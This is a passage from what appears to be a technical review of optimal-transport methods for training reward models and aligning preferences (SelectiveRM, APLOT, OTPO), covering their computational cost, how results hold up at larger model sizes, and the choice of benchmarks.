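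Transport takes up a larger share of the computation in SelectiveRM because the language model computes the embeddings only once, and training then updates a small network with about a million weights. The researchers acknowledge that the method needs more computation than ordinary training and that this could matter in very large online systems. With an exact solver whose time grows like n³ log n for a batch of n examples, increasing the batch from 512 to 2,048 would make each transport problem take about 78 times as long. One pass over the data would then have a quarter as many batches, so it would need about 20 times as much transport work.

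Li and colleagues say APLOT converges faster "without significant additional training consumption". A cost matrix for 128 pairs has only 16,384 entries, so the claim is plausible.

### Larger models and newer benchmarks

In their main experiments, these methods have directly trained models with at most about eight billion parameters. The OTPO paper acknowledges that its results may not carry over to models with hundreds of billions. SelectiveRM's tests go up to 72 billion, but the large model only supplies frozen embeddings. Its advantage over ordinary training didn't shrink with model size, and it reduced the error by 24 percent with the smallest Qwen model and 28 percent with the largest. Training all the weights of a large model is a harder test, because such a model can memorise wrong labels more easily and its embeddings change as it learns.

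The choice of benchmark matters most for APLOT. On the original RewardBench, several eight-billion-parameter reward models already average above 90 percent, which leaves little room for improvement. RM-Bench is harder, and APLOT's lead over the original Skywork model there is under two points. Li and colleagues don't report results on RewardBench 2, the harder successor to the original.

The later test of OTPO by Huang and colleagues didn't include DPO with equal totals, so it doesn't show whether transport or length control produced the gain.
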